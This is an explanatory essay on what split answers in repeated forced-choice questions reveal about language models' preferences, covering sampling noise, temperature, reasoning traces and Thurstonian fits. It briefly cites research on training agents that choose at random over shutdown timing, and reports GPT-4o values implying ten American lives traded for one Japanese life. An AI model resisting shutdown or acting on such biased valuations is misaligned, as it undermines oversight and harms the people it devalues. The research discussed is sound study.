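# When a language model's choices vary: sampling noise or incomparable options?

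## What might it mean when a model answers the same choice differently each time?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in which piece comes next. As a result, it may give different answers to the same question. This complicates research that uses repeated either-or questions to measure what a model favours, because the answers often split, and a split can have several causes.

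Suppose a town can afford to save its public library or a nearby wetland, but not both. A researcher asks a model ten times which it would rather see saved, and the model picks the library six times and the wetland four times. The format comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes. They described two states of the world, labelled A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice because it allows only the listed answers, with no option to decline. They asked each model most of the questions ten times.

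Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, attribute preferences to a model on an as-if basis, meaning that its choices can be explained as if preference orderings had produced them, whatever mechanism actually did. In this sense, a model can prefer a library to a wetland, or lack that preference, whether or not it has feelings about either.

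### Preference, indifference and incomparability

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", and use it to define the others. Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a chooser prefers the library to the wetland if the library is at least as good as the wetland but the wetland is not at least as good as the library. The chooser is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.

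A set of preferences is complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. A chooser with transitive preferences cannot prefer the library to the wetland, the wetland to a hospital and the hospital to the library. If a chooser's preferences over a list of options are both complete and transitive, they form a single ranking, perhaps with ties, and a researcher can assign each option a number that reproduces the ranking.

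Completeness can fail. If neither the library nor the wetland is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable for that chooser, and preferences that contain such a pair are incomplete. Sometimes more information or more thought would fill the gap. In other cases nothing would, because the options differ in advantages that the chooser cannot put on the same footing. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is close to the library and the wetland on a larger scale. (Philosophers' vocabulary varies here. Many call such pairs "incommensurable" and keep "incomparable" for a narrower class.)

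An indifferent chooser and one who finds the options incomparable both lack a preference, but they can respond differently to sweetening. Sweetening means improving one option slightly to see whether the chooser then picks it consistently. Suppose a reading room is added to the library, and a chooser with no noise in its choices prefers the new library to the old one. If the old library was exactly as good as the wetland, then by transitivity the new one is better than the wetland, and the chooser must now pick it every time. If the two were incomparable, the new library may still be neither better nor worse than the wetland. *The shutdown problem*, an essay on designing AI agents that do not resist being switched off, illustrates the contrast with everyday cases. One extra bill settles a choice between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, but a somewhat higher salary for one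 career may not settle a choice between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown.

If improving one option fails to settle the choice, that rules out indifference, but if the improvement does settle it, the options may still have been incomparable, since a large enough gain may overcome incomparability. The test also requires an improvement that the chooser notices. Adding one grain of sugar to a cup of coffee would not work, because nobody can taste the difference.

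Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's example, a person is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career does not seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several replies. Some philosophers hold that one career is better or that the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others hold that "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues that options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Repeated answers from a language model will not settle which of these accounts explains why a small improvement can fail to decide a choice. The answers might show whether the model's choices have this pattern at all, but only if we know where the randomness in them comes from.

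### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the researcher's question, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, including "A" and "B". The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. It divides each logit by a number called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all the tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this procedure is mathematically the same as a random utility model, in which each option's value is drawn at random at each choice and the option with the highest value is chosen.

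Suppose "A" stands for the library and "B" for the wetland, the temperature is 1, and nearly all the probability falls on these two labels. If the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by about 0.4, the model picks the library with a probability of 0.6, and the most likely result of ten draws is six libraries and four wetlands. With the same logits and a temperature close to zero, the model would pick the library all ten times.

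If the question doesn't change, the logits are practically the same in every run, so random sampling is always the immediate reason a one-token answer varies. But sampling doesn't explain why the two labels' logits are so close, when the same model gives one label nearly all the probability for many other pairs of options.

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each token of the reasoning is also a random draw, and it affects the tokens that follow. One run may begin with children who have nowhere else to read, another with migrating birds. When the model reaches its answer, one label may be almost certain in each run, but which label it is may differ between runs. Buchanan and Foster compare one-token answers to the fast, associative kind of human judgment that psychologists call System 1, as opposed to step-by-step deliberation. The answer format matters even without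 long reasoning. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites earlier findings that the option with the highest first-token probability frequently differs from the answer the same model gives when it writes in full. A choice probability such as 0.6 therefore means little without the prompt, temperature and answer format that produced it.

### Five explanations of the 6-to-4 split

The most familiar explanation is a weak preference plus sampling noise. The model prefers the library to the wetland only slightly, so sampling often picks the wetland. This explanation predicts that the same slight preference will appear in other comparisons. If the model usually chooses a hospital over the library, it will choose the hospital over the wetland slightly more often still.

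If the model is indifferent, it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and the uneven count comes from luck or a habit of breaking ties one way. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026), a paper about human judgments, illustrates indifference with a runaway trolley that can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the model is indifferent between the library and the wetland, any real improvement to either should shift its choices towards the improved option.

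Incomparability can produce the same split for nearly the opposite reason. In Flanigan and Si's contrasting example, the trolley can spare the chooser's mother or a thousand strangers. Strong considerations favour each side, and the chooser may have no way to weigh them against each other. If she is forced to answer, her answer may be arbitrary. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person in this position may pick at random and so reverse an earlier choice, which makes her look like someone with a clear ranking who makes mistakes. If the options are incomparable, slightly improving the library or the wetland should leave the split roughly unchanged.

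A model might also switch between rankings. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of complete rankings, one of which is drawn for each choice. If a ranking with the library on top is drawn 60 percent of the time, and one with the wetland on top is drawn the rest of the time, the choices again split 6 to 4. They suggest that the mixture could plausibly come from training, since models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many annotators. If they are right, pooled choices among three or more options may form a cycle, with A usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, even though each ranking is transitive.

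The last possible explanation is that the model is responding to the layout of the options, in which case its choice may have little to do with libraries or wetlands. *From Retrieval to Weights* cites evidence that models favour certain option labels regardless of what the labels stand for. Suppose the researcher shuffled the order of the options, and the library came first in six of the ten runs. A model that always answers "A" would then produce exactly the observed split without any random sampling. If this explanation is right, the choice will follow the position or the label when the researcher swaps the two options.

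Some of these explanations can be true together. Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position in the list can change the value a model attaches to it, but that this affects the model's choice only when it is close to indifferent. The order of the options might therefore decide a near-tie without changing choices where the model has a clear preference.

### Why noise is the default reading, and why the split cannot confirm it

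According to Chawla and colleagues, most research on model preferences has taken the first of these views, treating inconsistent choices as sampling noise around a single ranking. This is sensible because the software does introduce sampling noise, and standard statistical tools assume something very similar. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score and makes the choice probability a logistic function of the difference between two scores. A single ranking is also a simpler hypothesis than several, and easier to use.

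The drawback is that such a model cannot represent anything else. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based random utility models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry, reduce all the evidence about a pair to one difference in scores and turn any indecision into noise between decisive answers. A researcher who fits one of these models to choices between the library and the wetland will get a small difference in scores, regardless of why the answers varied.

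Ten answers are too few to estimate a model's choice probability precisely. A model with a probability of 0.6 gives exactly six libraries in about a quarter of such experiments, and a model with a probability of 0.5 or 0.7 does so in about a fifth. A thousand runs would estimate the probability much more precisely but would not explain it, because a weak preference with a logit gap of about 0.4, an arbitrary response to an incomparable pair, and a 60-to-40 mixture of two rankings can all produce the same probability of 0.6. Forcing a choice also removes answers that might help distinguish these explanations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let models say that the two options were equal or that it depends, and many did so often enough to suggest that forced answers frequently hide uncertainty or indifference.

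A definition might settle the question. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) say that an agent prefers one option to another only if it would choose it every time, and that it lacks a preference if it chooses at random between them. They argue that someone who picks one option 70 percent of the time cannot really prefer it, because he would then be deliberately taking the worse option the other 30 percent of the time. By this standard, the 6-to-4 split is a lack of preference. The definition suits their purpose, which is to train agents that choose at random between an earlier and a later shutdown, but it fits ordinary sampling less well. The softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, so strictly speaking a model would have no preferences, even between a saved library and a burnt one. *The shutdown problem* requires "reliable"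 choice instead, which avoids that result but leaves open how reliable the choice must be.

Someone who accepts the definition still has to separate indifference from incomparability. Economists have the same difficulty with people. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) treats random choice from indifference as fairly simple, but finds that separating an indifferent person from an indecisive one takes some care. To tell which applies to the library and the wetland, we have to ask the model further questions, such as the same pair in the opposite order, the wetland against a slightly better library, or each of them against a hospital.

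## What does the softmax add, and what does temperature change?

For one-token answers, lowering the temperature can't show whether a split is only noise. Suppose a model picks the library over the wetland six times in ten at temperature 1 and every time near temperature 0. This doesn't show that the model prefers the library and that the four wetland answers were accidents, because near temperature 0 the softmax gives almost all the probability to the option with the higher logit, regardless of why the two logits were close.

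### Softmax sampling as added noise

Write u(i) for the logit of token i and T for the temperature. Instead of computing probabilities, the software could draw a random number for every token, multiply it by T, add it to the token's logit, and choose the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are independent and all follow the standard Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token exactly as often as the softmax does. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and the probability of drawing a number below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Buchanan and Foster prove the equivalence in a few steps:

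1. If token i draws the number x, its total is u(i) + T·x. A rival token j ends up lower if its own draw is below x + (u(i) − u(j))/T.
2. By the Gumbel formula, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−x) · exp((u(j) − u(i))/T)).
3. The draws are independent, so the probability that every rival ends up lower is the product of these terms.
4. The density of the Gumbel distribution at x is exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)). Its second factor has the same form as the rivals' terms, with j equal to i, so it can join the product. The whole expression becomes exp(−x) · exp(−K·exp(−x)), where K is the sum of exp((u(j) − u(i))/T) over all tokens, including i.
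5. Integrating over every possible x gives the total probability that token i wins. The substitution t = exp(−x) reduces this to the integral of exp(−K·t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.
6. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u(i)/T) gives exp(u(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(u(j)/T), which is the softmax.

Economists call this the conditional logit model, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1972 to study human choices. An economist studying people has to infer the stable part of the value from their choices and assume a shape for the noise. But a researcher can read the logits of an open-weight model directly, since anyone can inspect its internal numbers, and knows the shape of the noise because the sampling software produces it.

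With only two labels, K is 1 + exp(−g/T), where g is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" and T is the temperature. The probability of "A" is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), the logistic function of g/T.

For the library and the wetland, with a gap of 0.4, this gives the library a probability of about 0.55 at temperature 2, 0.60 at temperature 1, 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.98 at temperature 0.1, approaching 1 as the temperature nears zero. The odds at any temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T, so a researcher who has measured the choice probability at one temperature can calculate it at others. A temperature sweep may still show that a provider's software does something other than plain softmax sampling, such as discarding unlikely tokens. But it can't show why the gap is 0.4, because a weak preference, an arbitrary response to incomparable options and a habit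 of answering "A" could each produce that gap, and the probabilities would then change with temperature in the same way.

If preference means making the same choice every time, the model would gain a firm preference at temperature zero, although only a software setting had changed.

### Does every logit gap count as a preference?

Two logits are numbers, so either one is higher or they are equal. If a researcher defines the preferred option as the one with the higher logit, and indifference as a tie, the model's preferences are complete by definition and no experiment could find an incomparable pair. That completeness therefore isn't evidence about the model. A person who tosses a coin to choose between law and music has a choice probability too, but we wouldn't infer from it that she values the two careers equally.

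Incomparability in a model would have to show up in how the logit gaps from several questions fit together. For example, a gap might barely change when the library gains a reading room. The softmax allows this. The logits put the labels in order within one prompt, but "library or wetland" and "wetland or hospital" are separate prompts. The model computes new logits for each, and nothing in the formula makes the answers consistent.

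Language models' choices often don't fit a single ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. Of the 60 sets of choices, 24 fitted no single ranking, even under a lenient test that required only that the higher-ranked violation receive at least half the probability. Sampling noise can't explain these failures, because the researchers read the probabilities of the first token directly instead of sampling answers. Chawla and colleagues likewise found that choices gathered across separate prompts do not fit one ranking plus equal, independent noise.

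### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster found far more order when they asked about investments. They gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10 and 55 percent. Seven were open-weight models and five were private models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None reasoned before answering. The prompt ended with the words "I choose Option", so the next token was the choice.

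For the open-weight models, the researchers read the logits from a single run. They asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 to 50 times. For most tests of the Google model, they used the token probabilities its provider exposes. They also presented the pairs with the labels swapped and took half the difference between the two gaps, which cancels any constant bonus for being listed first.

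They then scored each model on six conditions that economists expect stable preferences to meet. Every model scored perfectly on two of them. The models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than its rival (monotonicity), and when the researchers gradually changed a portfolio from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the choice probability passed through one half (continuity). The table gives the scores for the other four conditions, where 1 is perfect.

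| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
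| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Transitivity was high for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which still reached 86 percent. The test counts only which portfolio a model is more likely to choose, not how much more likely, so it is easier to pass than conditions that also constrain the size of the probabilities. Portfolios are also an easy case because, unlike libraries and wetlands, they can be described completely by two numbers and ranked with a simple formula.

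The reflexivity test measured the effect of layout by describing the same portfolio under both labels and checking whether "A" and "B" received equal probability. In most models they did not, and several models almost always gave the same letter. Position mattered less when the portfolios differed. Among the open-weight models, it never determined the answer in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined the answer in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those in which the two portfolios had equal estimated value.

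The last column concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with worse return and worse risk than either of the original two, and the odds between those two changed in every model.

Adding a third option can change the odds between the first two, even though the softmax itself obeys the independence condition. Within one prompt, the odds of "A" against "B" are exp(g/T), whatever the logit of "C". But adding an option changes the prompt, and the model computes all the logits again. If the town's list gained the option of saving neither the library nor the wetland, the gap between the logits for those two might no longer be 0.4. At temperature 1, a change of about 2.7 in the gap would produce the lowest independence score, Gemma 4's 0.122. A change that large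 could raise the library's probability from 0.60 to 0.96. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of only 0.16.

The completeness column, which is the easiest to misread, shows Buchanan and Foster's index of how much probability falls on the listed labels. It does not test whether a model can compare every pair of options. A model that gave "A" and "B" exactly half each for every pair would score 1.000, whether it was indifferent, undecided or ignoring the question. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability fell on other tokens. Some of these may be formatting marks, such as an asterisk before the letter, and others could begin a refusal to choose, but the index does not distinguish between them. Mazeika and colleagues instead use how confidently a model picks one side as a proxy for completeness. This has a related weakness, because an indifferent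 chooser has complete preferences but no confidence in either side.

Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility formula, a portfolio's expected return minus a penalty for risk. All twelve models were risk averse, and the largest risk penalty was nearly four times the smallest. The models also differed greatly in how strongly a difference in value affected their logits, which matters more for interpreting a split. One unit of utility corresponded to about 1.48 logit units in Gemma 4 and 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B.

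One portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Ignoring position, both models rank the riskier portfolio higher according to the fitted values. But at temperature 1, Gemma 4 would choose it more than 99.9 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only about 53 percent of the time. A researcher who saw only Llama's answers might easily mistake them for indifference. If the researcher also didn't know the temperature, they couldn't tell from the choices whether the model's logits were close together or the temperature was high, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio of the logits to the temperature.

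Flat logits can also improve a model's scores. A constant bonus of 0.4 for the first label gives a reflexivity of 0.80 at temperature 1 and 0.90 at temperature 2, though the model hasn't changed. Llama 3.1 8B has the flattest logits of the twelve models, which may partly explain why it has the best scores for both reflexivity and independence.

Training can change these habits. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each towards a chosen level of risk aversion. On portfolios outside the training set, the measured levels were close to both targets. Reflexivity rose above 0.98 in both versions. Independence rose slightly in one, to 0.95, but fell to 0.80 in the other.

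### When the model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, its choice probability is an average over all the reasoning texts (traces) it might write. Suppose that after 55 percent of traces the model picks the library with a probability of 0.99, and after the other 45 percent it picks the wetland with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of the library is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 0.55.

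A model answering in one token would produce this split from a logit gap of 0.2. Here the gap at the last token is about 4.6 in one direction or the other, and never close to zero. About 96 percent of the variance in the answers lies between traces. The last token alone would suggest that the model was nearly certain every time, while the tally of answers would suggest that it had almost no preference.

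Lowering the temperature for the last token alone would leave the split at 55 to 45. Lowering it for every token changes which traces the model tends to write, which can reverse the majority. In a simplified case, the first word of the trace determines the choice. The model opens with "Birds" 45 percent of the time and then always picks the wetland. It opens with "Children" 30 percent of the time and "Budgets" 25 percent, and after either word it always picks the library.

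| Temperature | Library's probability, one-token answer | Library's probability, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At low temperatures, the most common opening largely replaces the others, and it happens to lead to the wetland. So for a model that reasons, a temperature sweep gives some information about the mix of traces, rather than just reproducing a known curve. But we still couldn't tell from the sweep whether the traces diverge because the model switches between rankings or because it has no way to rank the pair.

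Experiments on other kinds of decision suggest that much of the variation arises between traces. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied how four open-weight reasoning models respond to 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five traces per request, and the researchers sampled five final answers from each trace. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 for compliance. The scores varied much less among answers that shared a trace than among all the answers to a request. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, partly because that model refused most requests. But all four models had some requests where different traces led to opposite outcomes, while answers from the same trace agreed.

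The direction may be settled early in the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the researchers fixed only the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue. With the first fifth fixed, the variance in whether the model refused was already below 0.2, out of a maximum of 1, and it fell further as more was fixed. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models also settled their decisions early in their reasoning.

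*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the reasoning text itself affects the answer by giving seven reasoning models one another's traces. The questions were ambiguous and people disagree on them, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The trace explained about 99 percent of the variance in how often the model's top answer was right, but the model reading the trace largely determined how probability was spread over the remaining answers. Most of the trace's influence appeared only near its end, probably because the text states its conclusion there. This is compatible with an early decision, since a trace can favor one answer from the start but state it only in the last sentence.

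The evidence closest to a choice between a library and a wetland comes from moral dilemmas. *MoReBench* (2025) replaced the reasoning traces of three open-weight models with reasoning by human experts, some of which argued against the model's own choice. It concluded that the content of a trace can materially influence the model's choice.

Reasoning before answering does not guarantee a near-certain last token. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models that reason before answering questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the answer was so nearly settled by the end of the reasoning that the spread of probability at the answer token no longer helped to predict mistakes. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the spread was still informative. Nor does reasoning necessarily make the content of the options matter more relative to their position. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of their models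 to explain their reasoning before choosing, differences in value affected the choices more strongly in all four, but so did position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus for the first option grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logit units, and in Qwen 3 8B it changed direction.

### Why answers can vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, yet identical prompts sometimes produce different answers. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, attribute this to rounding. Graphics processors store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations in a calculation slightly affects the result, and that order depends on what other requests the processor is handling. In the four models they tested, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly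 changed.

For a one-token answer, rounding changes the choice only if the shift is larger than the logit gap. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, says the variation that remains at temperature zero is limited to a few items where the model gives the top answers almost equal probability. Longer answers are more likely to vary, because rounding can change any token and one changed token can change all those after it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. These outputs differed in wording, but many of the differences may not have changed the substance of the answer.

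Consistent answers at temperature zero can also mislead. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) criticises running models at temperature zero because this replays a single trace and hides the others the model could have written. In the example with three opening words, the model would always save the wetland at temperature zero, although most of its traces at temperature 1 favour the library. Users also can't always set the temperature. GPT-5 doesn't allow it, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, and *M-GATE* had to omit the setting from its requests to some reasoning models.

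### How many answers are enough?

Sampling noise and estimation error both make a tally of answers uneven. Sampling noise is part of how the model answers, and it remains even if we know the choice probability exactly. Estimation error is the researcher's uncertainty about that probability after a limited number of answers, and it shrinks as the researcher collects more.

With ten answers and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model tends to choose the library more than half the time. A conventional test at the 5 percent level would detect the difference from 0.5 only about one time in twenty. To detect it 80 percent of the time, a researcher needs about 194 independent answers. The standard deviation of one answer is 0.5 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.49 when it is 0.6. The calculation multiplies the first by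 1.96 and the second by 0.84, adds the products, divides the sum by the difference of 0.1, and squares the result.

Smaller differences take many more answers to detect, about 783 to tell 0.55 from 0.5. Sweetening experiments also need many answers, because they compare two estimated probabilities. If adding a reading room raised the library's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the researcher would need about 388 answers to each version of the question to have the same chance of detecting the change.

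For one-token answers, researchers can avoid repeated sampling by reading the first-token probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did. But they warn that these tokens come before any reasoning, and that a model allowed to reason may reach a different conclusion. If the model reasons, researchers have to sample whole traces, because extra answers from the same trace add very little information. In the 55-to-45 example, 25 answers from five traces would give only about as much information as five independent answers.

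Another approach is to have the model write out a full set of probabilities in each answer. Huang, Diggans and colleagues did this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), using nine open-weight models and choices such as travel destinations. They repeated each question up to 20 times at temperature 0.2. The most probable options stabilized quickly, and the findings held at other temperatures, including zero. However, stable written probabilities may not match how often the model would choose each option.

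Mazeika and colleagues usually collected ten answers per question at temperature 1, which is too few to estimate the preference between any one pair of outcomes precisely. But they estimated the values of all their outcomes from many pairs at once, so errors in individual pairs could partly cancel. In an appendix, they tested how much the temperature and the number of answers mattered for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The average values they fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. Changing the number of answers made more difference, at least for GPT-4o.

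The check suggests that the estimates are stable, but its result largely follows from the softmax formula. For one-token answers, temperature divides every logit gap by the same number, which doesn't affect the correlation. The fitted values would therefore agree across temperatures whether the near-even choices came from weak preferences or from arbitrary answers to incomparable pairs.

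## What can a Thurstonian fit show?

A Thurstonian fit can show that a single noisy ranking predicts most of a model's choices, but not that two options are incomparable. It places every option on one scale, so it can account for an even split only as a near-tie or as noise. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the underlying idea in 1927 for human judgments. Mazeika and colleagues built a procedure on it that several recent studies of language models follow.

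### From answers to a scale

The 500 outcomes in that study range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a language model that always answered "A" counted as evenly split. They fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's value is an independent draw from its own bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

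The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y), so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 0.5 at 0, about 0.84 at 1 and about 0.98 at 2. If the library has a mean of 0.36, the wetland has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the library is chosen 60 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best match the observed choices.

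Shifting all the means by the same amount, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, leaves every probability unchanged. As *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes, the scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. For 500 outcomes, that leaves 998 adjustable numbers to fit 124,750 pairs, so a good fit is not automatic.

Asking about every pair ten times would take more than 1.2 million questions per model, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the scale. They then repeatedly chose new pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, asked the model about them, and refitted the scale. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is easy to predict when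 the means are far apart. With the same number of questions, a scale fitted this way predicted choices more accurately than one fitted to randomly picked pairs.

### What the fits have found

To test the scale, the researchers checked whether it predicted the more frequent choice in pairs they had left out of the fit. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. They also drew random sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent.

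The fitted values also predicted some other behaviour. In larger models, the value of a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 percent of the time. Linear formulas could also estimate an outcome's mean and variance from a model's internal activations, and in larger models these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the direct fit. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

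A single scale also fits newer models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, on four sets of 136 to 168 outcomes each. Three sets described saving people of different religions or nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth listed policies. The fits predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9 percent.

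Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The model gave the same answer all ten times for about 74 percent of the pairs. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled triads were cycles. The Thurstonian scale matched 92.8 percent of the choices, but Autenrieth had fitted it to those same choices.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to conversations. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's assessment of such work, they gave a model two transcripts as though it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They tested 56 models this way, and the larger ones again gave more coherent answers.

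Closely related methods give similar results when the choice has consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then do the one they had chosen. It fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for position. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (0.51). The evidence on cycles was weaker for occupational tasks, where excluding models with a strong position bias largely removed the trend.

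A good fit describes how a model answers choice questions, but it may not describe the model's other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked highly over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were just urged to try hard, judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time.

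### Why high scores leave room for incomparable pairs

Accuracy, cycles and confidence can all look excellent even when a model has no preference about many pairs. For example, a model might spread its outcomes evenly along a scale and reliably pick the higher one, except when two outcomes lie within 5 percent of the scale's length, where it picks either with equal probability. It would choose at random for about a tenth of all pairs. A researcher who knew the scale would still predict about 95 percent of the model's choices, because half of the guesses about the random choices would be right.

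Cycles would also be rare. If a triad contains only one coin-toss pair, the third outcome ranks above both or below both, so no cycle is possible. With two or three coin-toss pairs, the chance of a cycle is one in four. Only about 1.4 percent of triads would have that many, so about 0.4 percent of all triads would be cycles. This imaginary model roughly matches the published results for large models. Its scores would be the same whether the outcomes in each coin-toss pair were equally good, incomparable or too close for it to tell apart.

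Scoring can further hide near-even pairs. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each choice probability to a winner before measuring accuracy, so a 51-to-49 split counted the same as a unanimous choice. Autenrieth's data show that ties may have little effect on such a score. He reports 1,018 exact five-to-five splits in one place, and another of his figures implies about 1,800. The scale mispredicted only 742 pairs, so even with the lower number, at least 276 ties must have counted as correct predictions, though a tie has no winner to predict.

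When Zhou and Ackerman couldn't read an answer as a choice, they counted it as half a vote for each option. This is a reasonable way to keep the data complete. But if a model had replied that it couldn't compare saving a library with saving a wetland, that reply would have counted in the fit as evidence that the two were about equally good.

### Does decisiveness measure completeness?

Mazeika and colleagues mention that a chooser might not decide between every pair, which would leave "preferential gaps". Their forced choices can't record such a gap directly, so they use decisiveness, a model's average confidence in one side of a pair after pooling both orders. Larger models were more decisive, which they interpret as a form of emerging completeness. They add that it remains unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

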